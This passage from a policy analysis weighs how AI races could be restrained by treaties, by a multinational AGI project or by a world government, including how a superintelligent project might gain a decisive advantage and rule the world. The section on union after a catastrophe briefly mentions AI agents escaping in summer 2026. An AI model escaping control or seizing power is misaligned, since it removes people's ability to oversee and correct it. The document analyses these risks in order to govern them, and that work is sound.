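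A threat to destroy computers is easier to believe than a threat to destroy cities, because the government making it would not have to kill millions of people. For the same reason, a government might carry it out too readily. Another difference from nuclear deterrence is that a developer could copy a finished model to another country before an attack, so bombing its data centre might come too late.

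Deterrence also depends on whether a country that detects cheating is expected to act. Suppose a country would gain as much from cheating successfully as it would lose if its rival stopped it. It will be deterred only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 50%. If it thinks its rival has an 80% chance of noticing, but would attack only half the time after noticing, the chance of being stopped is 40% and it can expect to gain by cheating. A nuclear power might well think its rival would hesitate to bomb it.

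An agreement could make retaliation more likely by defining exactly what would justify it. Violations of a rule against unregistered clusters would be easier to establish than violations of a rule against seeking domination, which the two sides could dispute endlessly. The agreement could also specify a first step, such as demanding an inspection within days, to give an innocent country a chance to clear itself. The incident channel from September could help, although the two governments have not designed it for this purpose.

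### "The Manhattan Trap" and the hidden project

Katzke and Futerman, who treat the race between states as a stag hunt, published their paper shortly after a congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such a programme appeals most to people who think superintelligence would be militarily decisive. Trump expressed something close to this belief after Shenzhen when he told journalists that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd reports.

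If the belief is true and China's leaders share it, they would see an American lead as a threat to their country's survival. They would have reason to sabotage the American project, or even start a war, before the project could finish. If superintelligence gives no such advantage, China would not have this reason to attack, but the United States would also lose little by coming second and would have no need to race. Anyone who wants to race for this reason should therefore expect the country that is behind to try to stop the one that is ahead.

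A larger lead in AI gives the leading country more time for safety work and less reason to cut corners, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack while it still can.

Katzke and Futerman's argument leaves out the outcomes between the two extremes. Superintelligence might give a country a large advantage in trade and war without letting it disarm a nuclear power. The country that came second would then lose a lot, but not enough to start a war over. A government that expects this middle outcome can want to race without contradicting itself, and many of the officials who talk about winning probably expect something like it.

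One could instead accept that superintelligence would be decisive and reply that a hidden project could therefore decide who wins the race. The United States might agree to hold back and dismantle its largest training programmes, and then discover that China had continued in secret. The strength of this reply depends on how bad that discovery would be.

In the stag hunt from the worked example, each side gets 4 if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 40% chance that China will keep its word. It should race, because restraint is the better choice only if that chance is above 50%. Suppose inspectors, who never accuse an innocent country, then find nothing. If they had a one-in-three chance of catching a hidden project, the chance that China is keeping its word rises to exactly 50%. If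 they had a better chance of catching one, restraint becomes the better choice.

The result changes if losing to a hidden project is a catastrophe, worth −20 instead of 1. The United States should then hold back only if it is at least 96% sure that China is doing the same. If it starts out 40% sure, it would need inspections that catch a hidden project 97% of the time to become that confident. Someone who fears foreign domination and someone who doesn't can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same inspection system is good enough.

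The longer a hidden project takes, the more chances inspectors have to discover it. If they have a 20% chance each month, they have a 49% chance of discovering it within three months and a 97% chance within 16. A treaty is therefore safer if it starts while any secret project would still need a year or more to reach superintelligence. However, these figures assume that each month's chance is independent, which may not be true. If inspectors miss a site because they don't know it exists, they will probably miss it the next month too.

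Honest governments can also make cheating less rewarding by letting open projects continue. In Plan A, a secret project with 1% of the world's computing power would have to overtake dozens of companies using the rest. It could do so if its scientists found a much better method and kept it secret, or if the limits on open projects were strict enough for a small secret one to pass them. A treaty that stops everyone else gives a secret project much more time to succeed, which is a reason for MIRI's draft to limit even small clusters.

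### How a deal could end

A treaty can also end without anyone cheating. AI Futures separately analyze how their deal might decline. Plan A would have to survive for 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. Its chance of lasting that long would be 57% if it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, and 31% if it had a 10% chance.

In 2002 the United States lawfully withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, and in 2019 it lawfully withdrew from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, which it accused Russia of violating. An AI treaty would have to outlast several American presidents, any of whom could decide it was a bad deal and withdraw.

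Commercial pressure on the treaty would probably grow over time. If slow progress produces useful medicines and large profits, companies will argue that somewhat faster progress would produce more. If nothing goes wrong, voters may conclude that the danger was exaggerated, although the treaty might be the reason nothing went wrong.

The final years could be the most dangerous. Once both countries know roughly how to build superintelligence, a secret project would finish sooner, leaving inspectors less time to find it. The countries would also have less future cooperation to protect, like the players in the last rounds of the Amsterdam experiment. A government that expected the deal to fail would want to prepare, and its preparations might look like cheating to the other side.

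### Bearing on the five conditions

A treaty can partly meet the condition of reach, because few countries have enough chips to matter. If the United States, China and the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines all joined, the treaty would cover nearly every serious developer. Members could also deny chips to a country that stayed out, as long as it could not make its own. But a member can leave a treaty, whereas a world government could forbid secession.

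Verification could detect violations at declared data centres, although engineers still have to build and test some of the tools. It is much less reliable for hidden ones. A world government could find these more easily, since its police could enter any building with a warrant and its tax officials could examine any company's purchases. Treaty inspectors can usually enter only the places a state has agreed to open.

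Compared with a government, a treaty is weakest at enforcement. It relies on states to punish each other, and a nuclear power may doubt that any other state would dare to punish it. Against a company, though, a treaty can be as strong as the national law that implements it. The US government would not need a world government to shut down an American laboratory that broke the agreement. The implementing law could also protect companies from antitrust suits over a slowdown that it required.

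A treaty to restrain AI development depends on both governments wanting restraint, and it can't make them want it. In 2026 both said they wanted AI to remain under human control, but neither offered to develop it more slowly. Verification would help a government that wants to hold back but is afraid to do so alone, though it wouldn't persuade one that wants to win.

The talks can't show what would happen without internal rivalry, because a treaty would leave both states in place and is meant only to make their rivalry less dangerous. Companies would also remain rivals, and under Plan A there would be more of them at the frontier. Each government would have to police its own firms while wanting them to succeed, so it might be tempted to overlook violations that helped them. A world government's inspectors would have less reason to favour one country, unless the regions with the largest developers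 controlled the government.

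## An AI project that becomes the world government

A treaty or a world government could restrain the race to superintelligence only if it existed before somebody won. But the race could also produce a world government. *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might end up governing everyone, even if nobody planned it. MacAskill and Hadshar wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.

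They call their recommendations weakly held and present the note as unfinished work. They claim only that this possibility makes certain features of an AGI project more attractive, and they leave open whether those features are desirable overall. For example, they concede that putting governments in charge might concentrate power further, because governments have fewer checks on them than companies do. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* describes their recommended joint project mainly as a safer alternative to an American one, not necessarily as the ideal.

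### From the first AGI to a world government

The argument assumes that developers will be able to make an AGI follow instructions. Somebody then has to write those instructions and decide what happens when they are unclear or need changing. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the project's governing board to keep the final say. The board would then control both the AGI and the later systems the project builds.

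An intelligence explosion follows, in which AGI takes over AI research and quickly produces superintelligence. If the explosion is large enough, it gives the project a decisive strategic advantage. The project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar admit this is speculative.

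The project could then decide what happens to the world. It might give power back, by releasing its models to the public or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could force it to. The result would be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one supreme decision-maker, whether or not anyone called it a government.

This outcome is more likely if the explosion is fast, lasts a long time and does not depend on outsiders. A project that needed new chips from another country every month would be easier to stop. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. The American government's suspension of Fable 5 in June supports this. A government project has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment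 until they got a copy of the model. A coalition that included the chipmaking countries would be even harder to restrain.

A project run by several governments may be more likely than a company's project to dominate the world, but less likely to end in autocracy if it does, which complicates the recommendations. Suppose a company's project had a 5% chance of dominating the world and an 80% chance of ending in autocracy if it did, while the governments' project had a 40% chance of dominating and a 10% chance of autocracy if it did. The overall chance of autocracy would be 4% in both cases.

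### How large the leads were in 2026

No developer seemed close to dominating the others in 2026. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 53 points on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Open models, which anyone can download, were not far behind. Xiaomi reported about 46 points for its best one on 22 September, about 7 points below the top score two weeks earlier.

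However, public scores may understate private leads. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. A project about to gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep its best system private.

It is harder to tell whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

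If AI were already greatly speeding up research, its capabilities should be rising faster than before. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the rate was about 16 points a year, which is fast but not yet explosive.

A small lead could still become decisive if research suddenly sped up. Suppose the leader automates its research three months before its rival, and automation makes progress ten times faster. In those three months, the leader would make as much progress as it previously made in 30. At 15 points a year on Epoch's index, that is about 37 points, nearly the 41-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If automation only doubled the speed, the leader would be six months ahead at the old rate, and its rival could probably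 still compete.

The close competition of 2026 doesn't rule out a decisive lead, because much depends on what happens after AI takes over AI research. Even then, better software would not immediately give a project military power, because factories and power stations take time to build. A nuclear-armed state that saw the threat might act before they were finished.

### Why several governments should run the project

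MacAskill and Hadshar would rather have a government run the project than a company. A company's AGI would probably obey either the chief executive, who could then become a dictator, or the company's normal decision-making process. In the latter case, the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AGI worked. Even if none of this happened, a few large shareholders would have power over everyone else. Corporate governance wasn't designed to restrain political power, whereas democracies have some experience restraining it. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect a government to take over any successful private project eventually, probably in haste and without involving its allies.

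One reader of the forum version doubted that this practice would help much, since no elected government has ever had the chance to seize so much power so quickly. Officials might make the AGI serve just a few of them, as executives might.

Involving several governments should make it harder to turn the project autocratic. In MacAskill and Hadshar's very simple model, any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to do so. If four leaders have to agree, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

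That figure assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent of one another. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of an international wave of authoritarianism, and that each leader has a 70% chance of wanting autocracy if it happens and about a 14% chance if it doesn't. Each leader's overall chance of wanting autocracy is still 20%, but the chance that all four want it rises to 2.4%, about 15 times as high.

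Such waves do occur. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. The 44 include two likely members of the project, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. However, Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* notes that the same researchers still class it as an electoral democracy, with free and fair elections.

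The voting rules matter as much as the number of members. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with each other. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are essential to making chips. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone, so the simple model's safeguard would not apply to those decisions. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AGI or when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so both the United States and other founders would have to agree.

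The proposal also includes physical safeguards, in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half of the computers would be in other countries, and every founding government would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock it. These safeguards are more reassuring than a vote, which a superpower could ignore, but the switches would have to keep working even if American troops had surrounded the data centres.

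### Why Forethought rejects global democracy

The founders would represent less than a tenth of humanity. MacAskill and Hadshar's most practical reason for not including everyone is that the United States would then have to give up a great deal of power and might build AGI alone instead.

They also argue that a wider electorate would add little in the long run. Most of the beings whose interests matter, including future people, animals and digital minds, would have no vote either way. They value representation largely because it brings in diverse moral views, and they measure the gain in orders of magnitude. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while extending the vote to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only another 80.

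This way of counting makes leaving out most of humanity look almost harmless. By the same measure, replacing a dictator with a junta of ten people is as big an improvement as extending the vote from 800 million people to everyone. The diversity of views also depends on which countries join. The eight that MacAskill and Hadshar consider most likely to take part are the United States and seven of its rich allies, none in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

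Their most controversial reason is that a global electorate might favour authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the eight likely members.

The survey seems to be from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which does not give the 64% figure. Pew reports 31% support in the median country, the same as MacAskill and Hadshar's figure for the likely members. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population, so India (85% support) counts for far more than Sweden (8%). That is the right average if each person in the world has one vote, but if each country had one vote, the typical country in the survey would be no more authoritarian than the coalition.

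Approving of a strong leader is also different from wanting to abolish democracy. When Pew Research Center asked people how to improve democracy in their country, no more than 1% in any country suggested replacing it with something undemocratic. The question about strong leaders was also about people's own countries. An Indian who wants a strong Indian leader has little reason to want a strong American or Chinese leader to govern India.

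Authoritarian rule also has support in the countries likely to be members. In the United Kingdom, 47% of people with below-median incomes approved of it, compared with 27% of those who earned more. Among Americans under 30, 38% approved.

A better reason for caution is that 74% of people now live in autocracies, according to Nord and colleagues. If existing governments sat in a world assembly with votes in proportion to their populations, autocracies would have a majority. This supports excluding some governments, but not necessarily their citizens, who might vote differently in a free election.

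### Intelsat and temporary terms

MacAskill and Hadshar think nobody yet knows how to design a government for a world with superintelligence. They therefore want the project's first constitution to be temporary, so that people can write a better one after more thought and with the AGI's help. Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline of five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first.

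The model for this is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the American government wanted a quick success in the space race and wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. Congress passed a law in August 1962, and two years later the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. The network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

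| | Intelsat's interim terms, 1964 | Forethought's AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 60.1%, never to fall below 50.5% | 52% |
| Important decisions | The United States plus another 12.5% of votes | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Who does the technical work | Companies under contract | Companies under contract |
| Permanent terms | Negotiations began in 1969 | Within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |

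The allies accepted American control partly because the agreement provided for new terms later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of votes at 40% and removed COMSAT, an American company, as the network's manager.

The United States kept its promise, but it had expected its lead in satellites to shrink, so it was giving up influence it might have lost anyway. An AGI project could make its leading member much stronger by the time the temporary terms expired. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence if its dominance is growing. Even if it did sign, the other members might have no way to make it renegotiate once it was that much stronger.

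America's allies have more to bargain with than they had in 1964. The United States needed almost no foreign technology for its satellites, but for AI it needs Taiwanese chips and Dutch chipmaking machines. The allies would have to use this leverage early, since it would disappear once the United States had enough chips or could make its own.

The project would also fix each country's share of the votes. AGI could let a country's population grow very quickly, through digital citizens, or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. If votes were proportional to population, a country with 1% of the members' total population would have a majority of the votes after its population doubled seven times, as long as the others didn't grow. Giving every country one vote would avoid this, but people in about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as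 an American. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations change.

Another reader pointed out that the same problem could arise inside each democracy, where the faction that multiplied fastest could take over the government and its share of the votes in the world government. The reader also expected people to vote in national elections with the world government in mind, as Americans vote in state elections with Washington in mind. National politics would then merge into one global contest, and the member governments would be less independent of each other than the simple model assumes.

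### Why outsiders might race harder

The project would end the race within the coalition, because members would agree to train frontier models only through it. But if countries outside the coalition expected the winner to rule them, they would have reason to steal the model, skip safety precautions to catch up, or bomb the data centres. Katzke and Futerman predicted attacks of this kind on a national project that seemed to be seeking military dominance. A project that could become a world government might provoke such attacks even if all its members were peaceful democracies, since an outside country such as China would still lose its independence.

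In the 2013 race model, this fear corresponds to high enmity. With two teams whose capabilities are public, the chance of disaster is 67% if the loser expects nothing, and 19% if it expects 80% of what it would have gained by winning.

MacAskill and Hadshar therefore recommend giving outsiders major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Under the Forethought plan, a country that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. Such countries would also share 10% of the project's equity, half of it divided equally among them and half in proportion to population. A country that refused to stop would lose its AI-related trade with members.

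Outsiders could trust the project's promise of money more easily than its promise to respect weaker countries. If the project started paying early, they could see whether it kept its word, but nobody can test in advance how it would treat weaker countries once it had a decisive advantage. Outsiders would feel safer if they controlled some of the computers, but MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power. Plan A would avoid the problem by letting many companies catch up, so that nobody gained a decisive lead.

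The project might itself also speed up the race. Forethought wants it to train models perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise train, which would probably make AGI arrive sooner. But one developer would then have a large enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous points. This would be worthwhile only if rivals outside the project didn't speed up in response.

Forethought also thinks America's allies could push the United States into a joint project by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. Some countries could go further and threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. If the United States gave in, the result might be a safer project, but if it refused, the countries that had threatened attacks would have to carry them out or back down.

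### Caplan's warning and the federalist reply

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that people who want a world government to protect them from catastrophes could bring about a worse catastrophe. Econlib's *What the Future Holds* quotes his chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, in which he considers why totalitarian regimes have not lasted. War destroyed Hitler's regime, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died and others took over.

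A totalitarian regime could try to prevent this softening by shielding its future leaders from foreign ideas. But as long as freer countries exist, a regime that cuts itself off falls dangerously behind them. A totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to fall behind, and no foreign army could defeat it. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement toward world government, and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. An obedient superintelligence might solve it by enforcing a dictator's instructions long after the dictator's death.

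In Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He said the estimate involved guesswork and that he had never lost sleep over it. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, also describes the outcome as fairly unlikely, since a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself. A decisive strategic advantage might let an AI project do both at once.

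Caplan's conclusion depends on how dangerous a divided world is. He dismissed most of the catastrophes in the book, including those from AI, as too unlikely to worry about. Someone who thinks an AI race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster could accept his 5% estimate for tyranny and still want a world government, if it reduced the risk of an AI disaster to below 5% and tyranny was no worse than the disaster.

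World federalists reply that Caplan's argument works against a centralised world state but is much weaker against a federation, where countries would keep their own governments. A tyrant would have to overcome the member states as well as take over the central government. If some members stayed freer than others, people could compare them, so some of the outside influence that Caplan values would survive.

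The United States is a federation, so it is a partial test of this reply. According to Nord and colleagues, Congress's power to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025. Elections, which the states run, held up much better, so federalism may have protected them.

If a world federation controlled the only superintelligence, its members would be in a weaker position than American states, because they would keep their powers only as long as the centre allowed it. To answer Caplan, the federation would probably have to leave part of the AI under its members' control, as Forethought tries to do with shutdown switches and divided encryption.

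### Rule by a friendly superintelligence

If human rulers are the problem, a machine could rule instead. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, worries that new technologies are giving small groups the power to do enormous harm. Huemer (2020) extends the trend and suggests that a single person could eventually destroy everything, cheaply and easily. Some scholars recommend mass surveillance as a defence, but Torres argues that the same technologies are weakening states' ability to enforce the law. Torres thinks the only plausible escape is a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and based on a new social contract.

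A superintelligence would not grow old or take bribes, and it might stop a lone attacker whom no police force could find. But Caplan fears this permanence. Nobody could vote the superintelligence out if its makers got its goals slightly wrong. If people kept the power to switch it off, whoever controlled the switch would be the real ruler, and the world would again need rules about who votes and who can check whose power.

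The proposal also depends on solving what Torres calls the control problem, which is how to make sure that a superintelligence benefits people. Torres sees this as a reason to prioritize the problem. But developers would have to solve it before the superintelligence took charge, while they were still racing and had the least time for it.

### Bearing on the five conditions

A project with a decisive strategic advantage would meet the conditions of reach and enforcement better than any authority in the historical cases, because it could stop every rival. But it would gain this power only by winning the race, so it could not make developers cooperate during that race. It might prevent later races, but the prospect of its rule could make the first one more dangerous.

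The scenario gives little support to the condition of preference. The new government would pursue whatever goals its board had given the AGI, and under Forethought's plan one country would have most of the votes. The government could be careful because it would have no rival to beat, but nothing would force it to be.

Forethought's safeguards suggest that its researchers don't expect a single project to be free of internal rivalry. The project would have no competing laboratories, but its members could compete to control it, and controlling it would be worth more than any company's profits. The scenario can't show whether hidden projects would be detected, because nobody knows how well a superintelligence could find them.

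## How likely a democratic world government is and what its voters would want

A world government could also form without an AI project. States could federate by treaty, integrate gradually or unite after a catastrophe, or one of them could conquer or dominate the rest. These routes differ greatly in speed and in how likely they are to produce a democracy.

### Federation by treaty

The United States is the best example of a federation that states created by agreement. From 1781, thirteen states belonged to a confederation whose Congress could ask them for money but could not tax anyone, and they often paid only part of what they owed. In 1787, delegates met in Philadelphia to amend this arrangement but instead wrote a constitution for a federal government that could tax people and enforce its laws on them directly.

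Under the existing rules, all thirteen states had to approve any change. The delegates got around this by having the constitution take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only in the states that had done so. A single holdout therefore couldn't stop the others, whereas in the Amsterdam experiment one usually did. Rhode Island stayed out until 1790 and joined after the Senate voted to cut off trade with it.

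A world federation could also start with whichever countries were willing. The American union could manage without Rhode Island, but if the United States or China stayed out of a world federation, its laws would not cover some of the leading AI developers. Trade pressure would also work less well on either country, because they are the world's two largest economies.

The American states had recently fought a war together and still worried about Britain and Spain. *Political Integration without Warfare* (2012) notes that independent communities sometimes unite because a nearby government threatens to subjugate them. Humanity has no such neighbour. Fear of losing control of AI might have the same effect, but governments would have to fear AI more than they fear each other.

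This route is good for democracy because the founders can write elections into the treaty, and the members keep their own governments as a check on the new one. But it doesn't guarantee peace. In 1861, southern US states tried to leave the union to protect slavery, and a civil war followed.

### Gradual integration

The European Union grew out of a much smaller agreement. In 1951 six countries put their coal and steel industries, which they needed for war, under a common authority. They later added a common market, which needed common rules and a court to interpret them. Voters began electing the European Parliament directly in 1979. A country has to be a democracy to join the EU, so a government formed this way is also likely to be democratic.

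It is slow, however. After 75 years, the EU contains about 450 million people, between 5% and 6% of humanity. If a union of that size doubled its share of the world's population every 50 years, it would need a little over four doublings, or about 210 years, to include everyone. Requiring members to be democracies would make this harder, since about three quarters of people now live in autocracies. China could not join without first changing its political system.

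Integration can also stall or reverse, as Britain's departure from the European Union showed. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* examines how warfare contributed to the growth of states. It asks what went wrong with European integration and whether societies will keep growing until one covers the globe.

### Conquest and hegemony

Most large states grew by force. Carneiro's 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State* explains why war produced states in some places and not in others. In the Amazon, a village defeated in war could move elsewhere in the forest and start again. In the river valleys of coastal Peru, desert, mountains and sea left the losers nowhere to go, so they had to submit, and villages grew into chiefdoms and then kingdoms. If Carneiro is right, the whole Earth now resembles those valleys, because nobody can move beyond the reach of a sufficiently powerful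 state.

The best large-scale example is China, which the state of Qin unified by conquering its last rival in 221 BC. But the Qin dynasty fell within about 15 years. Carneiro describes a similar weakness in the chiefdoms of the American Southeast, where conquerors often left defeated chiefs in office for convenience, and the chiefs broke away when they could. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, replaced defeated chiefs with his own brothers and sons. This made his rule more secure by making it less representative, and a world conqueror would be tempted to do the same.

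Hegemony is a milder version in which one state becomes strong enough to set rules for the others. According to *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, each dominant power has been larger relative to the international system than the one before. The pattern seems to have reached its limit, because no state is large enough to replace a declining United States. A decisive lead in AI could change that by making a state or an AI project much more powerful than its population would suggest.

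Conquest is the least promising route to a democratic world government. It can lead to democracy, as it did in West Germany and Japan under Allied occupation after 1945. But the occupiers wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union, and they answered to voters at home who didn't want to pay for an endless occupation. A world conqueror would not need allies, and Caplan's objection that nobody outside could restrain it would also apply.

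### Union after a catastrophe

Major disasters have often led to new international institutions. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, point out that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. The International Criminal Court followed the Rwandan genocide and the wars in Yugoslavia. A disaster discredits existing arrangements and makes governments willing to consider ideas they had dismissed as unrealistic.

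But all three institutions fell far short of a government. The great powers kept a veto in the United Nations, and the plan for an atomic authority failed. In May 2025, members of the World Health Organization responded to the COVID-19 pandemic, which had killed millions of people, by adopting an agreement on future pandemics. The agreement states that the organisation cannot order countries to impose lockdowns or vaccinations.

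An AI disaster might produce a stronger response, but it would have to be bad enough to frighten governments without destroying their ability to act. The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 led only to voluntary promises and a channel for reporting incidents. A world government formed in a panic might also be less democratic than one formed slowly, since people in an emergency tend to accept powers they would otherwise refuse.

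### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Alexander Wendt thinks a world state will eventually form, by one route or another. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes him as perhaps the most influential American theorist of international relations.

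Wendt begins with what he calls the struggle for recognition. People and groups want others to treat them as having a standing of their own, and they fight when others refuse. Between individuals, this struggle eventually produces a shared identity and a state to protect it. The philosopher Hegel thought that states were too self-sufficient for the same thing to happen between them. Wendt disagrees because states with no government above them arm against each other, which makes war more and more destructive, and new technology makes it possible to govern larger territories. When war becomes too destructive, states can no longer protect their standing by themselves.

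Wendt expects the process to go through five stages, each of which responds to problems in the one before.

1. In a system of states, governments accept no limits on what they may do to each other.
2. In a society of states, they recognise each other's sovereignty but still fight wars.
3. In a world society, they settle their disputes peacefully.
4. Under collective security, they also defend each other against anyone who attacks.
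5. In a world state, they accept a common authority whose decisions bind them all.

This is a teleological explanation, which explains a process partly by its end. Wendt compares it to the growth of an embryo. A puppy will become a dog unless disease or death interrupts its growth, even though it doesn't aim to become one. People's choices affect how quickly a world state arrives and by which path, but he thinks they can't prevent it in the long run. He guesses that it will take 100 to 200 years, although he puts a question mark after the figure and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

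Shannon (2005) replies in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that Wendt's theory leaves too little room for human choice. Wendt is a leading constructivist, which means he thinks the behaviour of states depends largely on ideas that people can change. Shannon argues that a constructivist should regard a world state as possible but not inevitable. Wendt can answer that people's choices matter at every step, but it is hard to see what evidence could prove him wrong, since he sets no deadline and allows for long delays.

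The struggle for recognition can also create more states. After 1945, people in Asia and Africa who wanted recognition demanded independence from European empires, and membership of the United Nations rose from 51 countries to 193. Wendt could reply that people must win recognition as equals before they can unite on fair terms. This is plausible, but it means the same motive can break up a large state as well as create one.

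His point about destructive weapons is also weaker than it looks. Nuclear weapons have made war between great powers extremely destructive, and states have responded with deterrence rather than a common government. They may be able to rely on deterrence for a very long time.

Even if Wendt is right that the process leads to a world state, an AI disaster could end it first, just as an embryo can die before birth. This is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes a world state will make AI safe.

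### What 5,000 years of history suggest

Other researchers have tried to predict a world state by measuring how states have grown. Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million independent political units in 1500 BC, most of them villages, and 193 by 2005. If the number had fallen at a steady rate, it would have halved about every 310 years and would reach one around the year 4350. Carneiro gave no exact date, but told an interviewer that a world state would take hundreds of years and maybe thousands. He also said that societies never voluntarily give up their sovereignty, but the American federation and the EU at least partly contradict this.

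Counting states is a crude measure because it treats Tuvalu and China as equals. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, instead uses an effective number of states, which gives more weight to large ones. The formula is

*N* = *A*² / (*A*₁² + *A*₂² + …),

where *A* is the total area and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the areas of the individual states. If four states have 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% of the land, the effective number is 3, because the smallest one hardly matters. The same formula works for population.

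Over 5,000 years, the effective number of states fell from nearly a million to 24 when measured by area, and from about a thousand to 15 when measured by population. Extrapolating Taagepera's model gives a single state around the year 4000. The model assumes that the number by population is about the square root of the number by area, since large states tend to form where many people live. That fits the starting figures well, but the square root of 24 is about 5, not 15, so people are now spread across more states than the model implies.

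Two chapters by Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), both from a later book, give a range of dates for a world government. *How Top States Have Become Larger* extrapolates from the size of the largest state, and *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* extrapolates from the effective number of states. Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004), in *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, used records of 289 ancient cultures and found that political integration had accelerated over 12,000 years.

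| Source | Basis | Date of a world state |
|---|---|---|
| Wendt | Theory and a guess | About 2100 to 2200 |
| Taagepera | Effective number of states | About 4000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number of states | 3700 by area, 5000 by population |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Size of the largest state | 4400 by area, 5300 by population |
| Peregrine and colleagues | Archaeological records | Likely by 5000 |

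Taagepera and Nemčok think a single world state is highly unlikely much before the year 3000, if the past is any guide. They also warn that projections are not predictions, and that the number and size of states have often changed greatly within a hundred years. In *More People and Yet Fewer States* (2024), they note that the number of states has risen over the past century, despite the long-term trend toward fewer states.

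The largest states suddenly became much bigger around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, and Taagepera and Nemčok connect these jumps to faster communication. AI might cause another jump if it makes a very large state much easier to govern. But Taagepera found that large states have not become more durable in 5,000 years. They typically stay above half their peak size for about 130 years. A world state would have no foreign rivals to break it up, but it could still fall apart from within.

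### The race between AI and a world government

Forecasters also give low odds for this century. Metaculus, a website where the public makes predictions, asks *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?* In December 2024, the combined estimate from 145 forecasters was 6%, with a range from 2% to 16.7%. The government in the question would not have to be democratic or include everyone.

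For comparison with forecasts about AI, the table shows the chance that a world government will have formed by various dates, counting from 2026. The figures are an illustration, not a forecast, and assume that the chance of one forming is the same every year. One column uses a median wait of 150 years, the middle of Wendt's guess. The other uses a yearly chance that adds up to 6% by 2100, which implies a median wait of about 840 years.

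| Year | Median wait of 150 years | 6% chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 2032 | 3% | 0.5% |
| 2040 | 6% | 1% |
| 2050 | 10% | 2% |

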